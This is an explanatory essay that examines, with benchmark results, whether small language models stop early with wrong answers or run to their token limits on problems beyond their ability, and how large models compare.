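# Do small language models guess instead of abstaining on problems beyond their ability, and what does their token use show?

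## What do guessing, abstaining and running out of tokens mean?

A language model that meets a problem beyond its ability can give a wrong answer, say that it does not know, or keep writing until it reaches its length limit and is cut off. Some claim that small models, the kind that fit on a laptop or a phone, often stop with a wrong answer long before they reach that limit. If so, raising the limit would not help much, and users would get no warning that the answer is wrong. The evidence is mixed. Some small models do stop early, others run on without ever answering, and large models also stop short on problems they cannot solve. The claim is hard to assess partly because "early", "guess" and "cannot solve" each have more than one meaning.

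### Tokens, limits and finish reasons

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones. The model produces one token at a time, using all the text so far to produce the next. Hugging Face's *Text generation* guide explains that this continues until the output reaches a preset length or the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response. The model predicts this token the same way it predicts any other, and nothing in the process checks whether the answer is right.

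The preset length is the token limit. A tester or provider sets it, and the server enforces it by counting tokens. The model has no information about the limit unless the prompt includes it.

When a response ends, the server reports the reason. OpenAI's *Chat* reference defines the finish reason "stop" as a natural stop point or a stop sequence supplied by the user, and "length" as reaching the maximum number of tokens specified in the request. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* page lists "max_tokens" for the second case. Any claim about early stopping should start from this label, but the label can be misleading. A stop sequence can produce a "stop" when the model had not ended its response. And if the server's settings list the wrong end-of-response token, a model can finish a correct answer, then continue with unrelated text until it reaches the limit and the response is labelled "length".

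A token limit can cut off some models' responses even when it is well above what most models need. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested thirty-eight models on sixty graduate economics problems, after pilot runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Most models finished well below that, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit in three of six pilot calls, and Akimitsu raised it to 32,000 for the full study. Companies that host a model also set their own limits. One host of the thinking model DeepSeek R1 stopped responses near 4,000 tokens and another near 16,000. Such limits cut off more responses on the hardest problems, because the model writes longest on those.

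### Thinking models, instruct models and what counts as small

A thinking model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. An instruct model answers without a separate trace, though its answer may include some working. Many current models can do both. One is Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It thinks by default, but users can switch it to instruct mode. The sample code allows it 81,920 tokens with thinking on and 32,768 with thinking off. For an earlier 4B Qwen model that has no instruct mode, Alibaba recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for very hard math and programming problems.

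The reasoning trace usually counts towards the limit, even when the user cannot see it. Akimitsu found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often returned a single word or number after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. But one version of xAI's Grok returned more than 20,000 tokens under the 8,000-token limit and still finished on its own, because its reasoning tokens did not count. Two token totals are comparable only if both include the trace or both leave it out.

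"Small" has no agreed definition. *Less Is More* (2026), which deals with models inside a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses a range of 1 to 12 billion and includes a few models of about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion. Roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer is a workable definition, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also uses "under 10B" as a size class.

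A small model can use more tokens than a much larger one in the same family. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 2B model in the Qwen3.5 family, with thinking on, used about 390 million output tokens on the firm's set of tests, while the 397B flagship used 86 million. These totals don't show how many of the tokens went into wrong answers and how many into responses that never finished.

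### Four ways an attempt can end

An attempt at a problem has four possible endings:

- a right answer, after a natural stop;
- a wrong answer, after a natural stop;
- an abstention, in which the model ends its response without committing to an answer;
- a capped response, which the server cuts off at the token limit, often before any final answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any response that refrains from answering the question directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out what the question leaves out. This broad definition makes scoring harder. The benchmark used a second language model to judge which responses were abstentions, and its judgements were correct on 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand.

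Many tests record fewer than four endings. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses the three in its title and treats the eventual answer of a response cut off by the token limit as unknown. Abstention also needs its own category, because a grader limited to "right" and "wrong" will mark "I don't know" as wrong. Readers then can't tell from the results whether a model abstained or guessed.

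Testers also disagree about how to score responses that hit the token limit. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) counts them as wrong. A 2B model tested there left 62.5% of its responses to a set of mathematics problems unfinished even with 16,384 tokens, so most of its responses were marked wrong without containing a wrong answer. Akimitsu retries such responses and excludes any that hit the limit again. This avoids counting unfinished responses as errors, but it can inflate a model's score because the excluded problems tend to be the hard ones.

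Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 end in a right answer, 25 in a wrong one, 5 in abstention and 30 at the token limit. Accuracy over all attempts is 40%. Completed accuracy, the share of right answers among the 70 responses that stopped naturally, is 57%. Both figures are correct, but they give quite different impressions of the model.

### What an early wrong answer proves

If a model with a limit of 32,768 tokens stops naturally after a tenth of that and gives a wrong answer, the limit did not cause the failure. The server cuts off a response only when it reaches the limit, so with the same random draws the model would have produced the same response under a limit ten times as high. More working might still have helped if something had made the model continue.

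A wrong answer may be a guess, given with little reason to expect it to be right, or a confident mistake, supported by working that contains an error. The two can look identical in the log, with the same finish reason and the same modest token count. In one of the responses that Jiang and colleagues print, an 8B model went wrong because of a slip in long division, with no sign of guessing.

Akimitsu's experiment was partly an attempt to separate these cases. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. If the models had given up and guessed, their final answers should often not have followed from their written reasoning. But when the models were asked to explain, in 86% of responses without the passage and 85% with it, the answer followed from the reasoning shown. Token use did not rise either. Mostly, the models reasoned coherently towards a wrong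 answer. The problems contained a deliberate distraction, so the result may not carry over to small models on problems that are simply too hard, but it does show that a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of how a model reached it.

Repeating a question gives only weak evidence of whether a model is guessing. Akimitsu asked each question five times. With the distraction in place, models that have no reasoning mode became slightly more likely to repeat the same final answer, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent. These differences were only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to show that repetition reflects confidence or that inconsistency reflects guessing. The calls also used a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time where the provider honours the setting, so even a guess would mostly repeat.

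A measure of confidence, such as a probability the model generates as text or the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, is better evidence of whether a model is guessing. Scoring also matters because a test rewards guessing if it gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

### Short compared with what?

"The model stopped early" can mean that the response used a small share of the token limit, or that it was short compared with the model's correct responses. The same response can be early by one measure and late by the other.

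Imagine a hypothetical model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, whose right answers have a median length of 800 tokens and whose wrong answers have a median of 1,900. Judged by the limit, the model could seem to stop early on problems it cannot solve, because the typical wrong answer uses only 6% of the available tokens. But that answer is also more than twice as long as the typical right one, so the model could equally seem to work longer on those problems.

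The share of the token limit that a model uses depends heavily on the limit the tester chose. The same wrong answers would use 46% of a 4,096-token limit and just over 2% of an 81,920-token limit. Real tests in *The Coupling Tax* (2026) show the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 used 100% of a 256-token limit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 43.7% of a 1,024-token limit. A small share is therefore good evidence that the limit didn't prevent a correct answer, but poor evidence of how much effort the model made.

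Comparing a model with its own right answers removes most of that dependence, as long as few responses hit the limit. But right answers come mostly from easier questions, which need less working, so the extra 1,100 tokens in the invented example might come entirely from harder questions rather than the model's uncertainty. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question avoids this problem but requires many repeated runs.

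### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct and ten wrong. Bad calibration appears only over many answers, for instance when half of those hundred are wrong, so a single confident mistake does not show it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value below 0.5 means that the signal ranks the wrong answer as safer more often than not.

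Length can serve as such a signal, with shorter answers treated as more likely to be right. Suppose three right answers took 600, 800 and 2,000 tokens and three wrong ones took 1,500, 1,900 and 3,000. The right answer is shorter in seven of the nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

A confidence signal can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. If a model's stated confidence is 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled. A signal can also be calibrated overall without separating the answers at all, as when a model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%.

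### Unanswerable questions and questions that are too hard

Some questions have no acceptable answer for anyone. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of division by zero, which a formal rule excludes. Other questions lack information. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. They sort the questions that call for abstention into six overlapping kinds: those with no known answer, with a false premise, about events too recent for the model's training data, on matters of opinion, with missing context, and with an unclear intention. Researchers can also create unanswerable questions deliberately. The mathematics problems in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) were ordinary competition problems until researchers altered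 them, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an unrealistic condition.

A problem that is too hard for a model still has an answer, unlike an unsolvable one. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat solvability and difficulty as separate dimensions that call for different replies. The model should say that an unsolvable problem has no solution, and that a problem it finds too hard is beyond its ability. A program can settle whether some puzzles are solvable by trying every possibility, but there is no such test for difficulty, because it depends on the solver. Peng and colleagues estimate difficulty by having the model attempt a problem several times, and their training method encourages it to decline when its share of correct attempts falls below a threshold.

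On a hard but solvable problem, "I don't know" may be the best reply a 2B model can give but a failure for a much larger model, whereas both should give the same reply when asked to divide by zero. A model could also be good at noticing that a word problem is missing a number and still give wrong answers to olympiad questions instead of abstaining. The claim that small models guess is about problems that have answers, so a benchmark such as AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, tests it only indirectly.

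## Do small models stop early on problems they cannot solve, or run on to the limit?

Small models do both. On hard puzzles, instruct models with a few billion parameters usually stop after one or two thousand tokens, far below the limit, with a wrong answer. Thinking models of the same size write several times as much, and on hard mathematics they often reach the limit without an answer. Size matters less than whether the model is an instruct or a thinking model. Within one family, smaller models tend to write more than larger ones, which mostly counts against the claim that small models stop early.

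*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gave Sudoku puzzles to two models from Hugging Face's SmolLM family. Both almost always failed, but one stopped early and the other ran on much longer. SmolLM2, an instruct model with 1.7 billion parameters, used 139 tokens on average and was right 1% of the time. It always replied in the required format, so a user gets a full grid with no sign that it is wrong. SmolLM3, a newer 3B model that can think before it answers, averaged 6,622 tokens and was right 1.3% of the time. It gave an answer in the required format in only 26% of attempts, so a user waits much longer and mostly gets nothing usable.

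### Instruct models on puzzles that fit the limit

BeyondBench covers 101 models with 0.5 billion to 141 billion parameters. A program generates each puzzle afresh, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, logic grids, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and Boolean satisfiability (finding true and false values that make a logical formula true). Srivastava and colleagues count eight of the ten as NP-complete, which roughly means that a solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly when the puzzle is large.

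The program also estimates how many tokens a solution would take, and shrinks the puzzle by a fifth at a time until the estimate is at most 85% of the model's limit. For example, moving a tower of eight disks from one peg to another takes 255 moves at about 12 tokens each, or about 3,060 tokens. The stated limit is 32,768 tokens, so a model has room to write out the solution, but not necessarily to search for it.

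These are the hard-suite results for ten of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Type | Right | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | instruct | 1.1% | 1,743 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | instruct | 16.7% | 939 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | instruct | 33.6% | 875 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | instruct | 1.2% | 2,029 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | instruct | 26.9% | 887 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | instruct | 15.8% | 1,179 |
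| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8B | thinking | 25.9% | 6,182 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | thinking | 14.2% | 5,543 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | thinking | 37.0% | 5,786 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | thinking | 43.2% | 5,485 |

The published tables give one average token count per model, without separating right answers from wrong ones or counting the responses that hit the limit. For the smallest models, the overall average is close to the average for wrong answers, because nearly all of their answers are wrong. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 1.1% of the time and averaged 1,743 tokens. Even if its right answers had used no tokens, its wrong ones could have averaged at most about 1,762 tokens (1,743 ÷ 0.989). The same calculation gives a maximum of 1,126 tokens for the 7B model and 1,318 for the 72B one. All three maximums are below 6% of the stated limit.

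On puzzles they can't solve, instruct models typically finish with a wrong answer and leave most of the token limit unused. Small instruct models therefore do stop early, as claimed, but this isn't specific to small models, because the 72B model does the same.

Some responses are too short to contain any working. On Boolean satisfiability, several instruct models averaged 56 tokens, little more than the list of true and false values that the prompt asks for. At that length, Qwen2.5-3B was right 4.1% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 24.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 22.9%. These answers are the closest thing in the benchmark to guesses, but they aren't arbitrary, at least from the larger models, since accuracy rises with size while the length stays the same.

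Writing out more reasoning would probably have helped the instruct models. Qwen3-1.7B, a thinking model, averaged about 6,070 tokens on the same puzzles and was right 32.7% of the time, more often than the 72B instruct model. Qwen3 is a later generation with different training, so the extra tokens don't explain all of the gain. Still, a very small model that wrote out its reasoning could solve many of the puzzles, and the instruct models didn't write out theirs.

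The prompt encourages this by requiring a value for every variable in an exact format, with no way to decline. The benchmark therefore can't show whether these models would rather guess than abstain.

The instruct models also used no fewer tokens on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 331 tokens on the benchmark's easy suite, which consists mostly of simple operations on lists of numbers, and 1,085 on the hard suite, still well below the limit.

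Some small instruct models are also exceptions. On the medium suite, which asks for the next term of a number sequence, Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 7,382 tokens and was right 5.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7,590 tokens and was right 15.2% of the time. Larger models in the same families used far fewer tokens, 777 for Qwen2.5-14B and 709 for Llama 3.3 70B. An average near 7,400 would arise if about a fifth of the responses ran to 32,768 tokens and the rest took a few hundred. This could happen if a model sometimes kept extending the sequence without stopping, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

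### Thinking models on the same puzzles

The thinking and instruct versions of Phi-4-mini each have 3.8 billion parameters. On the hard suite, the thinking version used 5.2 times as many tokens as the instruct version and got 26% right instead of 16%. Most of the small thinking models averaged between 5,500 and 6,200 tokens, less than a fifth of the 32,768-token limit, so they still seem to stop early.

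This reading may be wrong. No open model's average exceeds 8,192 tokens on any of the ten hard tasks, although several thinking models come close, and some of the same models average more than 15,000 on the number sequences. A limit of 8,192 tokens is common, and if it applied to the hard suite, many of these responses were cut off rather than stopping early.

The format scores also suggest that responses were cut off. On the queens puzzle, the 14B model Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 7,369 tokens and gave an answer in the required format 1.5% of the time. The instruct version of Phi-4 averaged 468 tokens and did so 89.5% of the time. A model that can't solve the puzzle can still write down a list of column numbers, but a response that ends mid-reasoning contains no such list. Srivastava and colleagues state only the higher limit, so the lower one is conjecture, but it is plausible enough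 to make the hard-suite averages poor evidence that thinking models stop early.

A lower limit would also explain why token use seems not to vary with size among the Qwen3 models, which average about 5,500 tokens on the hard suite at both 0.6B and 32B. On the number sequences, where nothing suggests a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average falls from 15,030 tokens at 0.6B to 8,296 at 8B and 5,564 at 32B, while accuracy rises from 20% at 0.6B to 76% at 32B.

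### A 7B model that rarely finishes with a wrong answer

Testing the claim directly requires recording how each response ended as well as whether it was right. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, did this for one small thinking model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model was distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained to imitate text the larger model wrote. They gave it 200 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong US high-school students, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and checked whether it produced the marker that closes its reasoning trace.

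The model finished reasoning on 113 problems, after an average of about 4,100 tokens, and got 96.5% of them right. On the other 87, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens, and the scoring program found a correct answer in the unfinished text of only 11.5% of those responses.

That means the model stopped on its own with a right answer on 109 problems and with a wrong answer on 4. It ran to the limit on the other 87, 10 of which still scored as right. Of the 81 problems it failed, it ran to the limit on 77 and stopped on its own on only 4, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts.

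On the hardest third of the problems (numbers 11 to 15 in each exam, which runs roughly from easy to hard), the model closed its reasoning on 18 and got all of them right. It failed to close its reasoning on 41 and got none right. The same pattern held on the 30 problems of the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's training data ended. The model closed its reasoning on 11 of those and got them all right, and it got the 19 it left unclosed wrong.

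Oladri and colleagues ran the original 200 problems a second time, with a slightly less clear result. The model closed its reasoning on 124 problems and got 90.3% of those right, so 12 finished answers were wrong. The other 71 of its 83 failures still ran to the limit. The two runs differ even though both used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, because tiny rounding differences can change a long response.

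This result has three caveats. First, the token limit was low for a thinking model, less than a third of what Alibaba recommends for a 4B Qwen model, so some of the unclosed responses might have finished under a higher limit, though they were already more than twice as long as a typical successful one. Second, the study covers only one model, and distillation may partly explain why it runs on. Oladri and colleagues cite earlier work in which distilled models fell into repetitive loops more often than the models they imitated. Third, they saw no such split between finished and unfinished responses on two easier sets, where this model got 26% and 37.5% of the problems wrong, so running on is evidently not the only way it fails.

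A problem's position in the exam accounts for only about 19% of the variation in whether the model closes its reasoning. Position is a rough measure of difficulty because the exams span four decades and their order reflects what human students find hard.

Oladri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict early on which responses would never finish, using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). After 150 tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.608 using the best of the model's 28 layers. In a separate test after 50 tokens, activations from a middle layer gave 0.615, compared with 0.541 for surface signs such as repeated phrases and uncertainty about the next token.

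Even these modest figures are probably too high. Picking the best of 28 layers favours one that scored well by chance, and the scoring replaced any value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so noise would also have scored slightly above chance. The overall advantage of activations over surface signs had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If activations in the first few hundred tokens predict that a response will run on, they do so only weakly.

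### Within one family, the smaller model writes more

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and token use on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, counting the full response, including the reasoning trace. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 67.5% right with an average of 26,178 tokens per problem. Qwen3.5-9B got 21.5% right and used 4.4 times as many tokens, or about 115,000 per problem.

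Since 78.5% of the 9B model's responses failed, that average mostly reflects failures. It exceeds the 81,920 tokens in Alibaba's sample code for Qwen3.5-4B. The average doesn't show how many responses reached the limit and how many stopped just before it, but it is too high for a model that typically gives up early.

Du and colleagues call the result an "overthinking tax". Small models are cheaper per token, but they can lose that advantage by using more tokens. The 9B model used 4.4 times as many tokens as the 397B model, so it saves money per problem only if each token costs less than 23% as much. It used about 535,000 tokens per correct answer, nearly 14 times the 397B model's figure of about 39,000.

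Du and colleagues ran a varied group of models on a large pool of problems and dropped every problem on which average accuracy was below 10% or above 90%. The benchmark therefore leaves out problems that nearly every model fails, but it can still include problems that only small models fail, because these can easily average 50%. Judging by the 9B model's score, most of the 200 problems were beyond it, so the test is relevant to the claim.

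The second selection step is more of a concern because it kept the remaining problems on which token use varied most between models. This suits an efficiency benchmark, but it exaggerates the differences. On an ordinary set of problems, the gap between 9B and 397B would probably be smaller than 4.4 times.

Smaller models also used more tokens in other tests, though the size of the difference varied. In Artificial Analysis' totals for the same family, the 2B model with thinking on used more than four times as many tokens as the 397B model, across a set of tests not selected for variation in length. On BeyondBench's number sequences, Qwen3-0.6B used 2.7 times as many tokens as Qwen3-32B.

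Some larger models on the same benchmark answer briefly and are often wrong. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 3,776 tokens on OckBench and got 41.5% right, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,615 and got 44.5% right. By the same calculation as before, their wrong answers can't have averaged more than about 6,500 and 2,900 tokens, respectively. Both models fit "stops early with a wrong answer" much better than Qwen3.5-9B does. These averages don't show whether large models reduce their effort as problems get harder.

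### Small thinking models that do stop

Some small thinking models stop before the limit. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six small thinking models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on a simple auction task. The model sees what an item is worth to it and five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. It has to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the item's value and the bid. Each model made 648 decisions based on eBay prices.

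They first let the models stop on their own within 1,024 tokens, and then ran five of the six again with a limit of 4,096:

| Model | Parameters | Mean tokens (limit 1,024) | Capped at 1,024 | Capped at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8B | 1,002 | 87% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8B | 1,008 | 86% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 969 | 73% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 950 | 70% | 1.1% |
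| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 870 | 46% | 0% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 8B | 560 | 0% | not run |

With the lower limit of 1,024 tokens, most of these models seem to run on without answering. With the higher limit they almost always finish, after a median of 980 to 1,390 tokens, so the lower limit was cutting them off shortly before they finished.

The exception is IBM's Granite-3.2-8B, an instruct model whose optional reasoning mode Khaleti and colleagues switched on. It averaged 560 tokens, never reached even the lower limit, and often chose the wrong bid. When it could stop on its own, it recovered 72% of the profit gap between answering without reasoning and calculating the bid exactly. In another test, where they prevented the models from stopping before 768 tokens, Granite did no better. It recovered 65% of the gap, and 301 of its 648 answers differed from the calculated best bid.

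Because the task has an exact solution, they could trace where the value was lost. In Granite's unforced responses, 55% of the loss came from cases where it gave the best bid the highest value in its reasoning but then named a different bid. Another 27% came from arithmetic errors. Only 18% came from cases where it stopped before working out the best bid's value or finishing the list.

Stopping early explains only a minor part of Granite's errors, even though Granite is the clearest example of a small thinking model that stops early and gets things wrong. Most of the errors don't look like guesses, since the model did the relevant calculation and then failed to use it. But the task is deliberately easy, so we can't infer from it what Granite would do with an olympiad problem.

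*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on harder material, 30 sets of medical tasks, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Only seven models hit that limit in roughly 1% of runs or more. The two that hit it most often, in 13% and 8% of runs, have about 30 billion parameters. Of the small models among the seven, Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B hit it in 2% of runs and SmolLM3 in 1%.

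These models were often wrong. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the sets with checkable answers, average accuracy was about 15% for the smallest size class and about 29% for the largest. The rates of hitting the token limit combine easy and hard sets, so they may be higher on MedXpertQA alone. But for most models the overall rate is so low that nearly all wrong answers must have come after the model stopped on its own. Small models that fail on medical questions therefore mostly do finish with a wrong answer, as claimed.

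Small models don't stop early on problems they cannot solve. Warner and colleagues compared right and wrong responses from four models in each size class and found that the wrong ones were usually longer, regardless of the model's size or developer. They attribute this to longer reasoning on questions that are harder or whose answer the model has not learned.

The type of question may explain why models give an answer when they fail on medical questions but run to the limit when they fail on AIME problems. Many of the medical questions are multiple-choice, so a model can always pick an option, however bad its reasoning. Further reasoning also doesn't supply a missing medical fact. AIME problems list no options, and when one approach fails there is usually another to try.

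There is some evidence that small models guess more often than larger ones on medical questions. One of the question sets, Medbullets, has two versions that are identical except that one adds a fifth, wrong option to each question. A model that can reliably find the answer should score about the same on both, while random guessing would drop from 25% to 20%. Accuracy fell more for smaller models, and shuffling the order of the options also affected them more. This suggests that they had low confidence in some of their answers, including correct ones, but it doesn't show that they stopped reasoning too soon.

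### Is it thinking, training or size?

The Phi-4 family allows the fairest comparison of thinking and instruct models because the sizes match. On BeyondBench's hard suite, the thinking version used 5.2 times as many tokens at 3.8B and 6.5 times as many at 14B. In the Qwen3 family, a 30B thinking model used 2.2 times as many as its instruct counterpart. If a lower limit did cut the thinking models off, the true ratios are higher. But the two models in each pair were trained separately, so the comparison mixes the effect of the reasoning trace with the effect of the training that produces it. Turning thinking on and off in a single model, which the Qwen3.5 models allow, would separate the two effects.

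Training also matters among models of the same size and type, though less. Granite-3.2-8B used 560 tokens per auction decision, while Qwen3-8B, with a high enough token limit, used a median of 1,226. Among instruct models of about 8B on the hard suite, Ministral 8B averaged 872 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1,912. Both gaps are a little over twofold.

Size has a similarly strong effect, but contrary to the claim, larger models tend to write less. The average length of Qwen2.5's responses on the hard suite falls by half from 0.5B to 72B. Qwen3's median length on the auction task falls from 1,390 tokens at 4B to 980 at 14B. The differences on the number sequences and on OckBench are larger and in the same direction. The trend has exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote somewhat more than the 32B model, but the smallest models do not stop soonest in any of these families.

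Whether a small model runs to the limit may depend as much on the problem as on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are about the same size, and both were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model hit a limit of 4,096 tokens in 0.6% of its auction decisions, while the Qwen model hit a limit of 10,000 tokens on 43.5% of the AIME problems. A small thinking model can thus stop reliably in tests on easy tasks and still run to the limit on problems beyond its ability.

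The evidence on model size is therefore weakest for problems the models cannot solve, which are the ones the claim is about. Khaleti and colleagues report how often several sizes of one family reach the limit, but on a task that all of them can do. Oladri and colleagues report both how responses ended and whether they were right on sufficiently hard problems, but for only one model. Srivastava and colleagues cover many sizes, as do Du and colleagues, but both papers give only averages. A study could test whether small size itself contributes to early wrong answers by running every size of one family on the same very hard problems, with thinking on and off, and recording how each response ended.

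## Do large models also cut their effort short on problems beyond them?

Large thinking models usually write more as problems get harder, but several write less once the problems are far beyond them. Like small models, large thinking models often end a response on their own with a wrong answer and much of the token limit unused. They rarely stop quickly, though, and their failed responses to very hard problems typically run to tens of thousands of tokens.

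### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested thinking models on four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space.
- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
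- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Each puzzle has a size, N, which the tester can raise without changing the rules. The shortest Hanoi solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Checker Jumping with N checkers of each colour takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 when N is 4. Solutions to the other two puzzles grow roughly in proportion to N. Because only N changes within a puzzle, a change in token use is easier to attribute to difficulty than it is with ordinary problems, which also differ in subject and wording. A simulator checked every move.

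The models were OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

At first, the models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew. Accuracy then fell to nearly zero at a size that varied by model and puzzle. Around that size the traces began to get shorter, though most were still far below the token limit. They shortened most in o3-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, and least in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues kept this finding in the version they published at NeurIPS.

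Their method may have exaggerated the fall in token use, because they analysed only responses that followed the requested format, which includes a list of moves. If this filter removed responses cut off at the token limit, it removed the longest ones, and probably more of them on the largest puzzles.

### Do the objections explain the shorter traces?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that the failures came from the design of the test. Its objections mainly concern the drop in accuracy, so they can be correct without explaining the drop in tokens.

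Most models collapsed on Tower of Hanoi before nine disks, where listing the moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that this is well below the 64,000-token limit. By Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need 40,950 tokens and 13 need 81,910, so the objection that long solutions don't fit within the limit applies only to puzzles with 13 or more disks.

Long lists also leave more room for error. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of writing the 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk solution without a mistake. This could help explain why accuracy collapses, but not why the reasoning gets shorter.

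Abbreviation may better explain the shorter traces. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote out part of a Tower of Hanoi solution and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". A model that doesn't write out all 1,023 moves has less to work out, so its trace could shrink as the full list grows.

But abbreviation doesn't explain the other evidence well. The moves in an abbreviated list should still be correct, but Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made an illegal move within about the first 100 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. The traces also got shorter in most combinations of model and puzzle, even though only Hanoi solutions grow exponentially. Some models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

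Even where abbreviation is the right explanation, it doesn't contradict the finding. Lawsen suggests that models stop too soon because they misjudge how much room they have, which is a different reason from the one Apple's paper proposes.

Lawsen is right that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never cross in a boat that holds three people. A model that detected this might stop sooner, which could explain shorter traces from six pairs onwards, but not the shorter traces on the other three types of puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable crossings, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

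Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran few trials. The models could therefore state the method, but carrying it out was a separate difficulty. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Neither test shows why the traces got shorter.

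Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then dropped. No single request needed a long answer, so the length of the full solution can't be the whole explanation. The drop is less certain, because there were only ten trials per size and each run ended at its first mistake, so runs that failed early contributed only opening moves to the average.

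In a second set-up, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, struggling with four or more disks, but token use stayed high. In most trials, the copies made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. The same model can therefore cut its effort short or keep using tokens, depending on the set-up.

Token use did not fall on solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it used the most tokens on those.

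Abbreviation probably explains part of the drop in effort on Hanoi, and the unsolvable puzzles may explain some of it on River Crossing. The rest probably reflects how these early-2025 models really behave on these puzzles.

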